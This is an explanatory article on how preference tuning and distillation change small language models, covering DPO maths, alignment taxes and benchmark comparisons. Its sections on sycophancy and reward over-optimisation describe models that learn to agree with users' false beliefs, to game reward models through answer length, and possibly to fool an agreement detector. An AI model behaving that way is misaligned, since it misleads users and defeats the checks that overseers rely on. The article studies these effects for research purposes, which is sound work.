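# How preference tuning changes small language models: behaviour and capability

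## Small language models, preference tuning and the meaning of capability

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Its size is the number of its parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. "Small" has no official boundary, but a limit of about ten billion parameters includes most of the models that people run on a phone or laptop. Developers usually release such a model as an assistant. They first train it to predict text, then train it further on judgments about which of two answers is better, a step called preference tuning. Tests of the resulting model reflect both what it can do and what the last stages of training taught it to do by default.

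SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, is available both as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and as a tuned assistant. Hugging Face's release notes, *SmolLM3* (2025), include the sample prompt "Give me a brief explanation of gravity in simple terms." The two answers described here are invented for illustration. The base model might continue the prompt as if it were a line on a school worksheet, adding a 100-word limit and then an instruction to explain the difference between mass and weight. The tuned model might reply that gravity is the pull between things that have mass, and that it keeps people on the ground and the Moon in orbit.

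The second answer is clearly better, and a marking script would give it the point. But the base model was trained only to continue text, and the worksheet is a good continuation. Given the opening of an encyclopedia entry ("Gravity is the force by which"), the same model will probably finish the definition correctly, so its failure on the first prompt is weak evidence about what it has learned about gravity. The way a text ends can also mislead a tester. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) explains that the base models in Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 family finish with one special marker and the tuned models with another. A script that waits for the wrong marker can let a correct answer run on into unrelated text.

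*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the distinction with a misconception that half of all people hold. A good model should have information about the misconception but should not repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. The paper describes preference training as selecting the desired responses from a much wider stock of knowledge and abilities. It is an open question whether preference training does anything beyond this selection.

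### The training sequence

The Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which makes it a convenient guide to the usual stages of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web text, code and scientific papers. A shorter phase of 100 billion tokens favours mathematics, code and general knowledge questions. The last phase, which uses 50 billion tokens for the 7B model, adapts the model to long documents and produces the base model.

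In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developers pair prompts with example answers and train the model to reproduce each answer token by token. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 used about 2.15 million of these pairs. After SFT, the model responds to a request by answering it. Preference tuning then uses about 260,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, to make the model more likely to give answers like the better one.

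Developers have two main methods of preference tuning. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two candidate replies at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better reply, while those trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful one. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to score replies. The language model then wrote new replies, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, called the reference model, because the reward model's scores are only accurate for text similar to its training data.

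Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, tested it on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

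Some developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the reward. In Olmo 3, a mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, while code has to pass test cases. This stage overlaps with preference tuning because it also includes open-ended chat prompts, for which another language model grades the reply between 0 and 1. The stage names also leave out part of a model's training history. For example, the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which answers without visible reasoning, starts from the SFT checkpoint of the reasoning version. In a trial at 7B, this starting point raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8.

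### How developers make small models

Gemma 4's two smallest models, E2B and E4B, are labelled by their "effective" parameters, 2.3 and 4.5 billion, but have 5 and 8 billion in total when the tables that turn tokens into numbers are included. Compression reduces E2B's text-only weights from 4.6 to 0.8 gigabytes, and according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page, both models run offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. Alibaba's Qwen3 family includes four models under ten billion parameters, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion.

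Many small language models are trained with the help of larger ones through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". The student can imitate the teacher's written answers, or it can learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the single token in the text. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes how Google used the second method to pretrain its smaller models, so even a base model can be partly derived from a larger one.

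Qwen3 is the clearest case after pretraining. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), only the flagship models go through all four stages: SFT on long worked reasoning, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, more SFT to combine a "thinking" mode with a direct one, and a final round of reinforcement learning that includes a reward model of human preferences. The models from 0.6B to 14B skip these stages. They first imitate answers from larger models, then write their own answers and are trained to bring their token probabilities closer to those of Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship. This takes a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process. Comparing the released Qwen3-1.7B with its base model therefore doesn't measure what preference tuning does to a 1.7B model, because the preference tuning was applied to the teacher.

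SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 are preference-tuned, but larger models wrote much of the data for their later training stages. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on reasoning text from DeepSeek's R1 and filled gaps in the SFT data with answers from Qwen3-32B. To build preference pairs for the model's reasoning mode, it used Qwen3-32B's answer as the better one and Qwen3-0.6B's as the worse. The Olmo 3 team used the same two Qwen models for many of its pairs and took SFT answers from several large models, including R1 and GPT-4.1. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the synthetic data generation for Olmo 3's later stages at about 4.9 million GPU hours on one supercomputer. Pairs of this kind encode the difference between a strong model and a weak one rather than any person's preference.

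Imitation can raise a small model's test scores without any preference tuning. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports results for the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which scored 38.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. After SFT on answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model thirty times its size, it scored 53.4%. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B as teacher, it scored 51.8%. SFT on another model's answers can therefore produce a 15-point gap between a base model and an assistant, but the scores alone don't show whether the student learned arithmetic from its teacher or only learned to set out arithmetic it could already do.

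Developers describe these gains in different ways. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models that handle images as well as text, says that SFT "activates latent reasoning skills" while distillation transfers a teacher's capabilities. Ettinger and colleagues argue that preference tuning adds capability beyond what SFT can give. They found that further SFT on Qwen3-32B's reasoning made the Olmo 3 reasoning model worse, but the same kind of answers became useful when DPO paired them with much poorer ones. In the 7B Instruct model, scores on the MATH benchmark rose from 65.1 after SFT to 79.6 after DPO and 87.3 after the final reinforcement learning. The gain from DPO is large, but a 32B model helped to write the data, so one could reasonably call it a form of distillation.

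Modern base models have already been trained on some assistant-style text, so a comparison that uses one as its baseline can miss part of what such training does. Olmo 3's second pretraining phase deliberately includes instructions and reasoning traces, and SmolLM3's last pretraining phase does something similar. Qwen3's pretraining corpus contains trillions of tokens generated by earlier Qwen models, some in the form of questions and instructions.

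### Behaviour and capability

A model's behaviour is what it does under a given prompt and sampling setting (the rules for picking each next token from the model's probabilities). Its capability is what people can get it to do within a stated budget of prompting, sampling or further training. Researchers call this effort elicitation. The definition needs a budget because almost any network could learn almost any task with enough further training, and would therefore count as capable of it.

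The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's abilities come from pretraining and that tuning mainly selects a format. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that its central words, "knowledge" and "capabilities", never had a precise meaning. They propose using program length, measured in bits, instead. They call a model adaptable to a task if some program shorter than a chosen limit, with access to the model's weights, reaches a chosen score. The program may contain a prompt, a few adjusted parameters or training examples, all of which count towards its length. In SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, pretraining made strong scores reachable, but sometimes only with programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After the later training stages, far shorter programs reached the same scores.

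A simpler budget is the number of tries. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports Qwen3-1.7B-Base on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, with eight attempts at each:

| Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024 | Attempts that were correct | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 3.8% | 13.3% (4 of 30) |
| After SFT | 12.9% | 36.7% (11 of 30) |
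| After SFT and reinforcement learning | 14.2% | 36.7% (11 of 30) |

The left column describes behaviour and the right column a modest kind of reach. SFT changed both. The reinforcement learning, which ran for only 100 steps, made correct answers slightly more frequent but did not change the number of problems within reach. This is weak evidence, since a single problem is worth 3.3 points. On the HMMT 2025 contest, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts from 13.3% to 20.0%, but on AIME 2026 it lowered the share from 30.0% to 26.7%.

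A latent capability is one that a model does not show under ordinary prompting but does show after a small, stated effort. For example, a model may translate badly when simply asked but well after seeing two worked examples. A withheld capability is a latent capability that the model has been trained not to show. For example, a model may have learned to decline chemistry questions but still answer them correctly when the request is reworded. Calling a capability withheld takes more evidence than calling it latent, because it also claims that training is the reason the model does not show it.

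### Five things tuning can do to an ability

Tuning can create an ability, make it easier to reach, leave it unchanged, train the model not to display it, or destroy it. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs to test both the base and tuned models twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a stated effort to elicit the ability that is the same for both models. Comparing released models with ordinary prompts omits the two elicitation tests.

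| Effect of tuning | Base, ordinary prompt | Base, with effort | Tuned, ordinary prompt | Tuned, with effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Created | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Easier to reach | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Unchanged | any result | any result | same as base | same as base |
| Withheld | either | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| Lost | either | succeeds | fails | fails |

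Real scores are percentages, and one model can show several of these effects on different tasks. A harder problem is that "fails with effort" only means the model failed with the effort testers made. A verdict of "created" can change to "easier to reach" if a more patient tester draws a thousand samples from the base model and finds the skill there. More thorough testing of the tuned model can likewise change "lost" to "withheld". Further training, when used to elicit a skill, has the opposite weakness because it may teach the skill it was meant to uncover. A sensible control is to give the same training to a comparable model that never had the skill. If the tuned model learns the skill much faster, it had retained some of it.

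A model's score can also drop because it stops finishing its answers properly, even if it hasn't lost a capability or begun withholding it. In one run of the Qwen3-1.7B experiments, the researchers followed SFT with self-distillation, where a model serves as its own teacher. Correct attempts on AIME 2024 fell from 12.9% to 2.5%, while the share of answers in the expected format fell from 61.3% to 5.8% and the average answer grew from about 22,000 tokens to 36,000. The model had certainly stopped finishing its answers properly, but it may also have forgotten some mathematics, and we can't tell from accuracy alone how much each contributed to the drop.

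A loss of capability that appears after preference tuning may originate in an earlier stage of training. Hugging Face found that SmolLM3 did worse after preference tuning on RULER, a test of work with long documents. The team traced the decline mainly to the earlier training on reasoning text, and partly to the limited length of the preference examples. A comparison of scores before and after preference tuning would have suggested that the preference data was the cause. The team restored the base model's RULER score by averaging the tuned model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint, in a ratio of nine to one.

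### Whether findings carry over between sizes

Much of this could differ between small and large models. Bai and colleagues applied the same RLHF procedure to models of many sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. The small models got worse on a wide range of ordinary language tests, losses that Bai and colleagues called severe "alignment taxes". The 13B and 52B models did better after RLHF when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. This suggests that RLHF made existing abilities easier to draw out, as worked examples in the prompt already did. They caution in a footnote against extrapolating from small models to large ones, and the same caution applies to extrapolating from large models to small ones.

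There are two plausible reasons for the difference. A small network has less spare capacity, so new habits are more likely to overwrite old skills; Bai and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models forget less under fine-tuning. It also has fewer latent abilities for tuning to bring out. Neither reason implies a specific size threshold, and the 2022 result may overstate the problem for current models. SmolLM3 was pretrained on 11.2 trillion tokens, far more than small models were in 2022.

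A model's size affects which DPO settings work and how reliably the results can be judged. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 base models, from 0.6B to 14B, with SFT and then DPO, varying the learning rate and the strength of the tie to the reference model. At 4B, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart on Elo, a rating scale built from head-to-head comparisons. DPO's gain over SFT was 176 points, but the worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point. A finding that DPO damages a small model may therefore reflect only the learning rate used, and settings that worked at one size did not reliably work at the next. Two language models acting as judges ranked nine DPO configurations in nearly the same order at 1.7B and above, with rank correlations of 0.90 or more. At 0.6B the correlation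 was −0.27, possibly because the model's answers differed too little for the judges to tell them apart.

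## What the training objective implies

The tie to the reference model, whose strength Mahadik and colleagues varied, is one half of a formula that RLHF and DPO share. The other half is the reward. For any one prompt, training looks for the model p that maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(p ‖ q)

where y is a complete answer and r(y) is its reward. The reference model, usually the model after SFT, gives the answer a probability q(y), and the model in training gives it p(y). E[r(y)] is the average reward of answers sampled from p. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the reference model. The full objective averages all this over the prompts in the training data.

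Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time. Rafailov and colleagues list preventing this collapse among the reasons for including the penalty.

### The optimum and the DPO loss

The model that maximises the objective has a simple form. Take each reference probability, multiply it by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by the sum of all these products, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. Call the result s:

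s(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this equation for the reward gives r(y) = β log(s(y)/q(y)) + β log Z. Substituting that into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(p ‖ s). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero when p equals s and negative otherwise, so the objective is highest when p equals s.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. DPO gets around this with a standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A lead of one reward point, for example, wins 73% of comparisons. Only the difference between two rewards matters, so when Rafailov and colleagues substituted the expression for r(y), the term β log Z cancelled. What remains is a loss that anyone can calculate from the two models' probabilities.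 For a pair in which people preferred a to b, it is

loss = −log σ( β [ log(p(a)/q(a)) − log(p(b)/q(b)) ] )

The quantity β log(p(y)/q(y)) acts as the model's implicit reward for an answer y, and DPO fits it to the preference data as one would fit a separate reward model.

### A worked example

Suppose that β = 1 and that a model can give four kinds of answer to a factual question, each either right or wrong and either friendly or plain. The table gives invented probabilities for two reference models. Both are right 25% of the time and friendly 20% of the time. Model A's friendly answers are right as often as its plain ones, while only one in twenty of model B's friendly answers is right. An answer earns one point for each rewarded quality it has.

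| Kind of answer | Model A | A, rewarded for correct and friendly | A, rewarded for friendly only | Model B | B, rewarded for friendly only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, plain | 20% | 28.3% | 14.9% | 24% | 17.9% |
| Correct, friendly | 5% | 19.2% | 10.1% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Wrong, friendly | 15% | 21.2% | 30.3% | 19% | 38.4% |
| Wrong, plain | 60% | 31.2% | 44.7% | 56% | 41.7% |
| All correct answers | 25% | 47.5% | 25% | 25% | 19.9% |

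For the first reward, the multipliers are 1 for no points, e (about 2.72) for one point and e² (about 7.39) for two. The four products are 0.544, 0.369, 0.408 and 0.600, and dividing each by their sum, 1.921, gives the third column. Accuracy nearly doubles, to about 48%, although model A could already give all of these answers.

Rewarding friendliness alone doesn't change model A's accuracy, but it lowers model B's by five points. Model B has lost no knowledge, since dividing out the same multipliers would restore it exactly, but the drop would appear on a benchmark as an alignment tax.

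How much preference tuning can change a model's answers depends on β. An answer's probability can grow by at most a factor of exp(R/β), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. That limit is 7.4 in the example, but Rafailov and colleagues tried values of β as low as 0.05 in one experiment, which allows a factor of about 485 million when R = 1. An answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts could then become the tuned model's usual answer.

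### The covariance rule and sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule that covers all three results. Let g be any measurable property of an answer, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. When the reward has only a weak pull (β is large compared with the differences in reward),

change in the average of g ≈ Cov(g, r) / β

where the covariance is over answers from the reference model. A behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it tend to earn more than the rest. For a yes-or-no property with frequency f, the covariance equals f(1 − f) times the difference in average reward between answers with and without the property. (In their paper β multiplies the reward, so a larger β there means a stronger pull.)

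The rule predicts that model A gains 18.75 points under the double reward and that model B loses 4. The true changes are a gain of 22.5 and a loss of 5.1. The rule also suggests that RLVR should cause less trouble. If the reward is correctness itself, correct answers always receive a higher reward, so accuracy on a given prompt cannot fall. It stays at zero if the reference model is never right, because f(1 − f) is then zero.

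Under stronger optimisation (smaller β), average reward no longer reliably predicts which answers become more common. Suppose that every answer agreeing with a user's mistake scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, and it becomes more common at β = 2 but less common at β = 1, where exp(r/β) gives much more weight to the rare corrections that score 3. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind and an exact version of the rule, which replaces r with exp(r/β) and β with Z.

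They use the rule mainly to explain sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. In one of their test prompts, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure. If answers that agree get a higher reward on average than answers that correct the user, mild optimisation will make the false answer more common.

The preference data determine whether agreeing or correcting answers get the higher mean reward. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters and there is enough data, the difference in mean reward equals the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower mean reward. For example, if 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons and the other 10%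 win only 1%, raters prefer agreement 54% of the time, but correcting answers have the higher mean reward.

Raters who favour agreement may find it kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worse when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. Bai and colleagues collected their data this way, but the conjecture remains untested.

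To see how common the problem is, the team had models write 128 answers to each of several thousand prompts that contained a user's belief or challenge. The team used a system instruction to tell the models to agree with the user in half of the answers and to be accurate in the other half. Three public reward models, with 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. For all three, the agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The team then sampled N answers per prompt from an 8B model after SFT and kept the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

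This is good evidence for the mechanism, but weaker evidence for its size. The two instructions also produced different writing styles, and a reward model may score an encouraging tone higher. A rate of 30–40% also means that the reward favoured correction on most prompts, so we can't infer from the count whether sycophancy should rise or fall overall. An 8B checkpoint was more sycophantic after RLHF than its SFT version. For small models, the factor f(1 − f) suggests a larger shift, since they are more often unsure of the facts. But earlier studies cited by Shapira and colleagues found that sycophancy tends to increase with model size, so uncertainty can't be the only factor.

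The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing this agreement is β log(m₁/m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the reference model's averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting answers. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, the penalty is zero. Of all the models that agree no more often than the reference model, this penalty produces the one closest to the ordinary RLHF solution. It does not reduce the sycophancy already in the reference model, and it needs a reliable detector of agreement, which the model might learn to fool during training. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a cruder agreement penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model selected among sampled answers.

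### Shared parameters

So far each prompt has had its own set of probabilities, which training could adjust freely. But in a neural network, the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt, so a change that makes one answer more likely will alter many others. The objective covers only the prompts in the tuning data, and most benchmark questions are not among them, so tuning can affect their scores only through the shared parameters. Scores could rise, since practice at checking one kind of calculation may help with another, or fall, if training on chat overwrites something the model needed for code.

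*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when answers share parameters, DPO can lower the average reward even with unlimited, error-free preference data. The paper's example has three answers with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, equal reference probabilities, and a model with one adjustable parameter. Increasing the parameter makes the first answer more likely and the second, the best answer, less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO increases the parameter to fit them. With β = 2, the average reward falls from 2.00 to about 1.88. RLHF with the true reward could not lower the average reward, because leaving the parameter unchanged is always possible and incurs no penalty.

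A smaller network has fewer independent ways to change its answers, so side effects of this sort should affect it more. This is an inference from parameter counts, and a one-parameter example doesn't show how often the problem occurs in a network with half a billion parameters. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF hurt their small models more, which is consistent with this inference but could have other explanations, such as poorly chosen training settings.

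### When both answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities from the reference model, so it can improve while both answers become less likely. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of 10%, and training lowers the better one to 5% and the worse one to 1%. At β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, and 14 percentage points of probability move to answers outside the pair.

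Some of this would happen even under the ideal solution. An answer should become more likely only if its reward exceeds β log Z, so if both answers in a pair are poor by the model's usual standard, both should become rarer. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a similar condition for a single DPO step: an answer becomes more likely when its true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the chance implied by the current model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that probabilities should also fall when preference tuning follows SFT on the preferred answers, because almost any movement away from the reference model then makes those answers less likely. In their experiments, performance first improved as these probabilities fell, then got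 worse.

Nothing in the loss controls where the probability goes. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. In Gemma-2B, training on the same pair lowered the probability of "No" from 0.65 to 0.44, and "yes" again gained. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained.

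Razin and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why DPO can lower the preferred answer's probability. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token, and a DPO step pushes the state along the difference between the two answers' vectors. If the answers are "No" and "Never", their vectors are similar, so the part they share cancels out. The remainder may have little to do with refusal and can point towards "Yes". For longer answers, the researchers derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. In three models, training on the most similar pairs lowered the preferred answer's probability the most, while training on the least similar pairs raised it.

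Razin and colleagues found the same problem in a realistic setting when they used DPO to train two already tuned models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Refusal rates instead fell from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the training data mostly contrasted one refusal with another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop.

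Long training can cause a broader version of this. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so pushing one answer down raises others, mostly those that were already likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it intensifies when the rejected answer is already improbable. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured it in Pythia-410M. The log-probability of rejected answers fell by 26.35, but it also fell by 11.90 for preferred answers and by 27.55 for unrelated ones. When they weakened the push against rejected answers that were already very unlikely, the log-probability of preferred answers rose by about 1.2 instead, though the gap between preferred and rejected answers grew less.

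The evidence doesn't show that falling likelihood affects small models most. In Razin and colleagues' single-prompt tests, the 2B model was the most stable of the three, and in the refusal experiment the 8B model lost more than the 2B one. Mouiche and Bahi's remedy also helped two 7B models, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to small ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes falling likelihood as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

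### Over-optimised rewards

The objective takes the reward as given, but in practice the reward is an estimate of what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model that is accurate on average can still mislead, because optimisation favours answers whose scores are too high. The covariance rule likewise implies that any trait associated with overestimated answers, such as length, will become more common along with real quality.

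In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6B reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from the 6B model, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller reward models' scores kept rising, while the 6B model's score rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the 6B model's score followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and a and b are fitted constants. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better results. A KL penalty protected against the decline no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

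The size of the language model made little difference. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters each reached their best true score at almost the same distance from their starting point, and the gap between predicted and true score was nearly the same. This counts against the idea that small models are especially prone to over-optimisation, at least down to 1.2 billion parameters.

DPO gives a different result. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries. At the same settings, the 1B model moved much further from its reference model and started getting worse almost at once, while the 6.9B model was more resistant. The 1B model's implicit reward also depended much more on the length of a summary. Even at 6.9B, runs with a weak tie to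 the reference model usually peaked after a quarter of the data.

A difference between RLHF and DPO could reconcile these findings. In RLHF, the language model and the reward model are separate networks, and the reward model's size is the one that matters. In DPO, one network does both jobs, so a 1B language model has a 1B reward model, which is likely to rely on simple cues such as length. If this is right, a developer can protect a small model from this problem by training it against a larger reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports some support for this in a 7B language model. With a 7B reward model, training tended to raise the reward by making answers longer. With a 72B reward model, answer lengths were much more stable, and accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest was around 3% higher. The explanation is still untested below 1B, where any useful reward model would be larger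 than the language model it trains.

### Which of the five effects are possible

The ideal solution readily allows three of the five effects. Tuning can make an ability easier to reach, as in the example with model A, or leave it unchanged if the reward is unrelated to it. Tuning can also make a model withhold an ability, because penalizing correct chemistry answers on one set of prompts need not affect the same answers on reworded prompts.

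The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a positive number, so strictly speaking it cannot make an impossible answer possible or a possible answer impossible. However, language models almost never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, and with a small β the solution can change these probabilities enormously. An ability that no realistic number of samples would find in the reference model could become routine after tuning, and a routine ability could become that hard to find. Under any definition of capability that limits the number of samples, the ideal solution can therefore create and destroy abilities too.

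Actual training has even fewer restrictions. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, training on some prompts could improve a skill on others where the reference model had almost no chance of success, or damage a skill that the preference data didn't cover. The objective doesn't imply that preference tuning merely selects among existing abilities. That may still be true of most small models in practice, but only experiments can establish it.

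## Benchmark scores before and after tuning

The most direct experiment is to give a model the same tests before and after tuning. The first results, from 2021 and 2022, suggested that small models lose some ability during alignment training and large models lose little or none. Newer results don't show such a simple pattern, and some of the reported differences come from how researchers prompted the models and marked the answers.

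### How the alignment tax became tied to size

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested whether a prompt alone would cause an alignment tax. They wrote fourteen fictional conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, 4,600 words in all, and placed them before the test questions. Their seven models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For two tests of writing Python functions, they used versions of the models with extra training on code. With the prompt, the smaller models did significantly worse on these tests, while the 13B and 52B models did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, with no clear dependence on model size.

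A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the small models can't have lost any coding skill. Askell and colleagues presume that the prompt confused the models. The link between size and the alignment tax therefore first appeared in an experiment that could change the models' behaviour but not their capability.

OpenAI's InstructGPT models followed a few months later. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned GPT-3 at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers for SFT and rank model outputs to train a reward model. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Raters then compared each model's answers with those of the 175B model after SFT. The 1.3B InstructGPT model did better in these comparisons than the original 175B GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in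 its prompt.

This doesn't mean the 1.3B model knew more. When the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, the 175B GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories, while the 175B InstructGPT started telling the story. About 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming like this, and only about 18% asked for classification or question answering, which benchmarks usually test.

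On public benchmarks, RLHF lowered scores in reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most likely continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. The HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, but the other three scores remained below GPT-3's. A stronger KL penalty worked less well because it cut the reward considerably and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores.

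Bai and colleagues found that average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell after RLHF for their small models but rose for their 13B and 52B models. The benchmarks were MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), Lambada, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, the easy and hard halves of the ARC science test, and TriviaQA. When asking whether alignment training compromises capabilities, they concluded that for large models the answer is "an almost-categorical no".

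The choice of tests may explain some of the disagreement with InstructGPT. Five of the seven benchmarks are multiple choice, and none is a reading or translation test like those on which InstructGPT stayed behind GPT-3. The large models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, which requires a written answer. Tuning might therefore make a large model lose some accuracy on written answers, and an average dominated by multiple choice would barely show the loss. The two studies are easier to reconcile for small models. Tuning generally improved InstructGPT's results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but the 1.3B model trained with the pretraining mix did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size.

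### Trading reward against forgetting

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked one small model, OpenLLaMA-3B, through preference tuning. After SFT, the model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best, and the researchers trained the language model on the selected answers, then repeated the process. They measured drops in scores relative to the SFT checkpoint, so their results exclude any harm from SFT itself.

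As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints could have shown a gain, a loss or no change, depending on when training stopped.

Lin and colleagues tried several remedies, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added parameters, and distilling from the SFT model. All of them reduced forgetting at the cost of some reward. The best trade-off almost always came from the simplest method, which averages the model's weights from before and after RLHF:

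new weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

Here α is between 0 and 1. The averaged model also beat replay of pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when the researchers replayed up to four times as much text as they used for RLHF. They suggest that replay falls short because even this much text is only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

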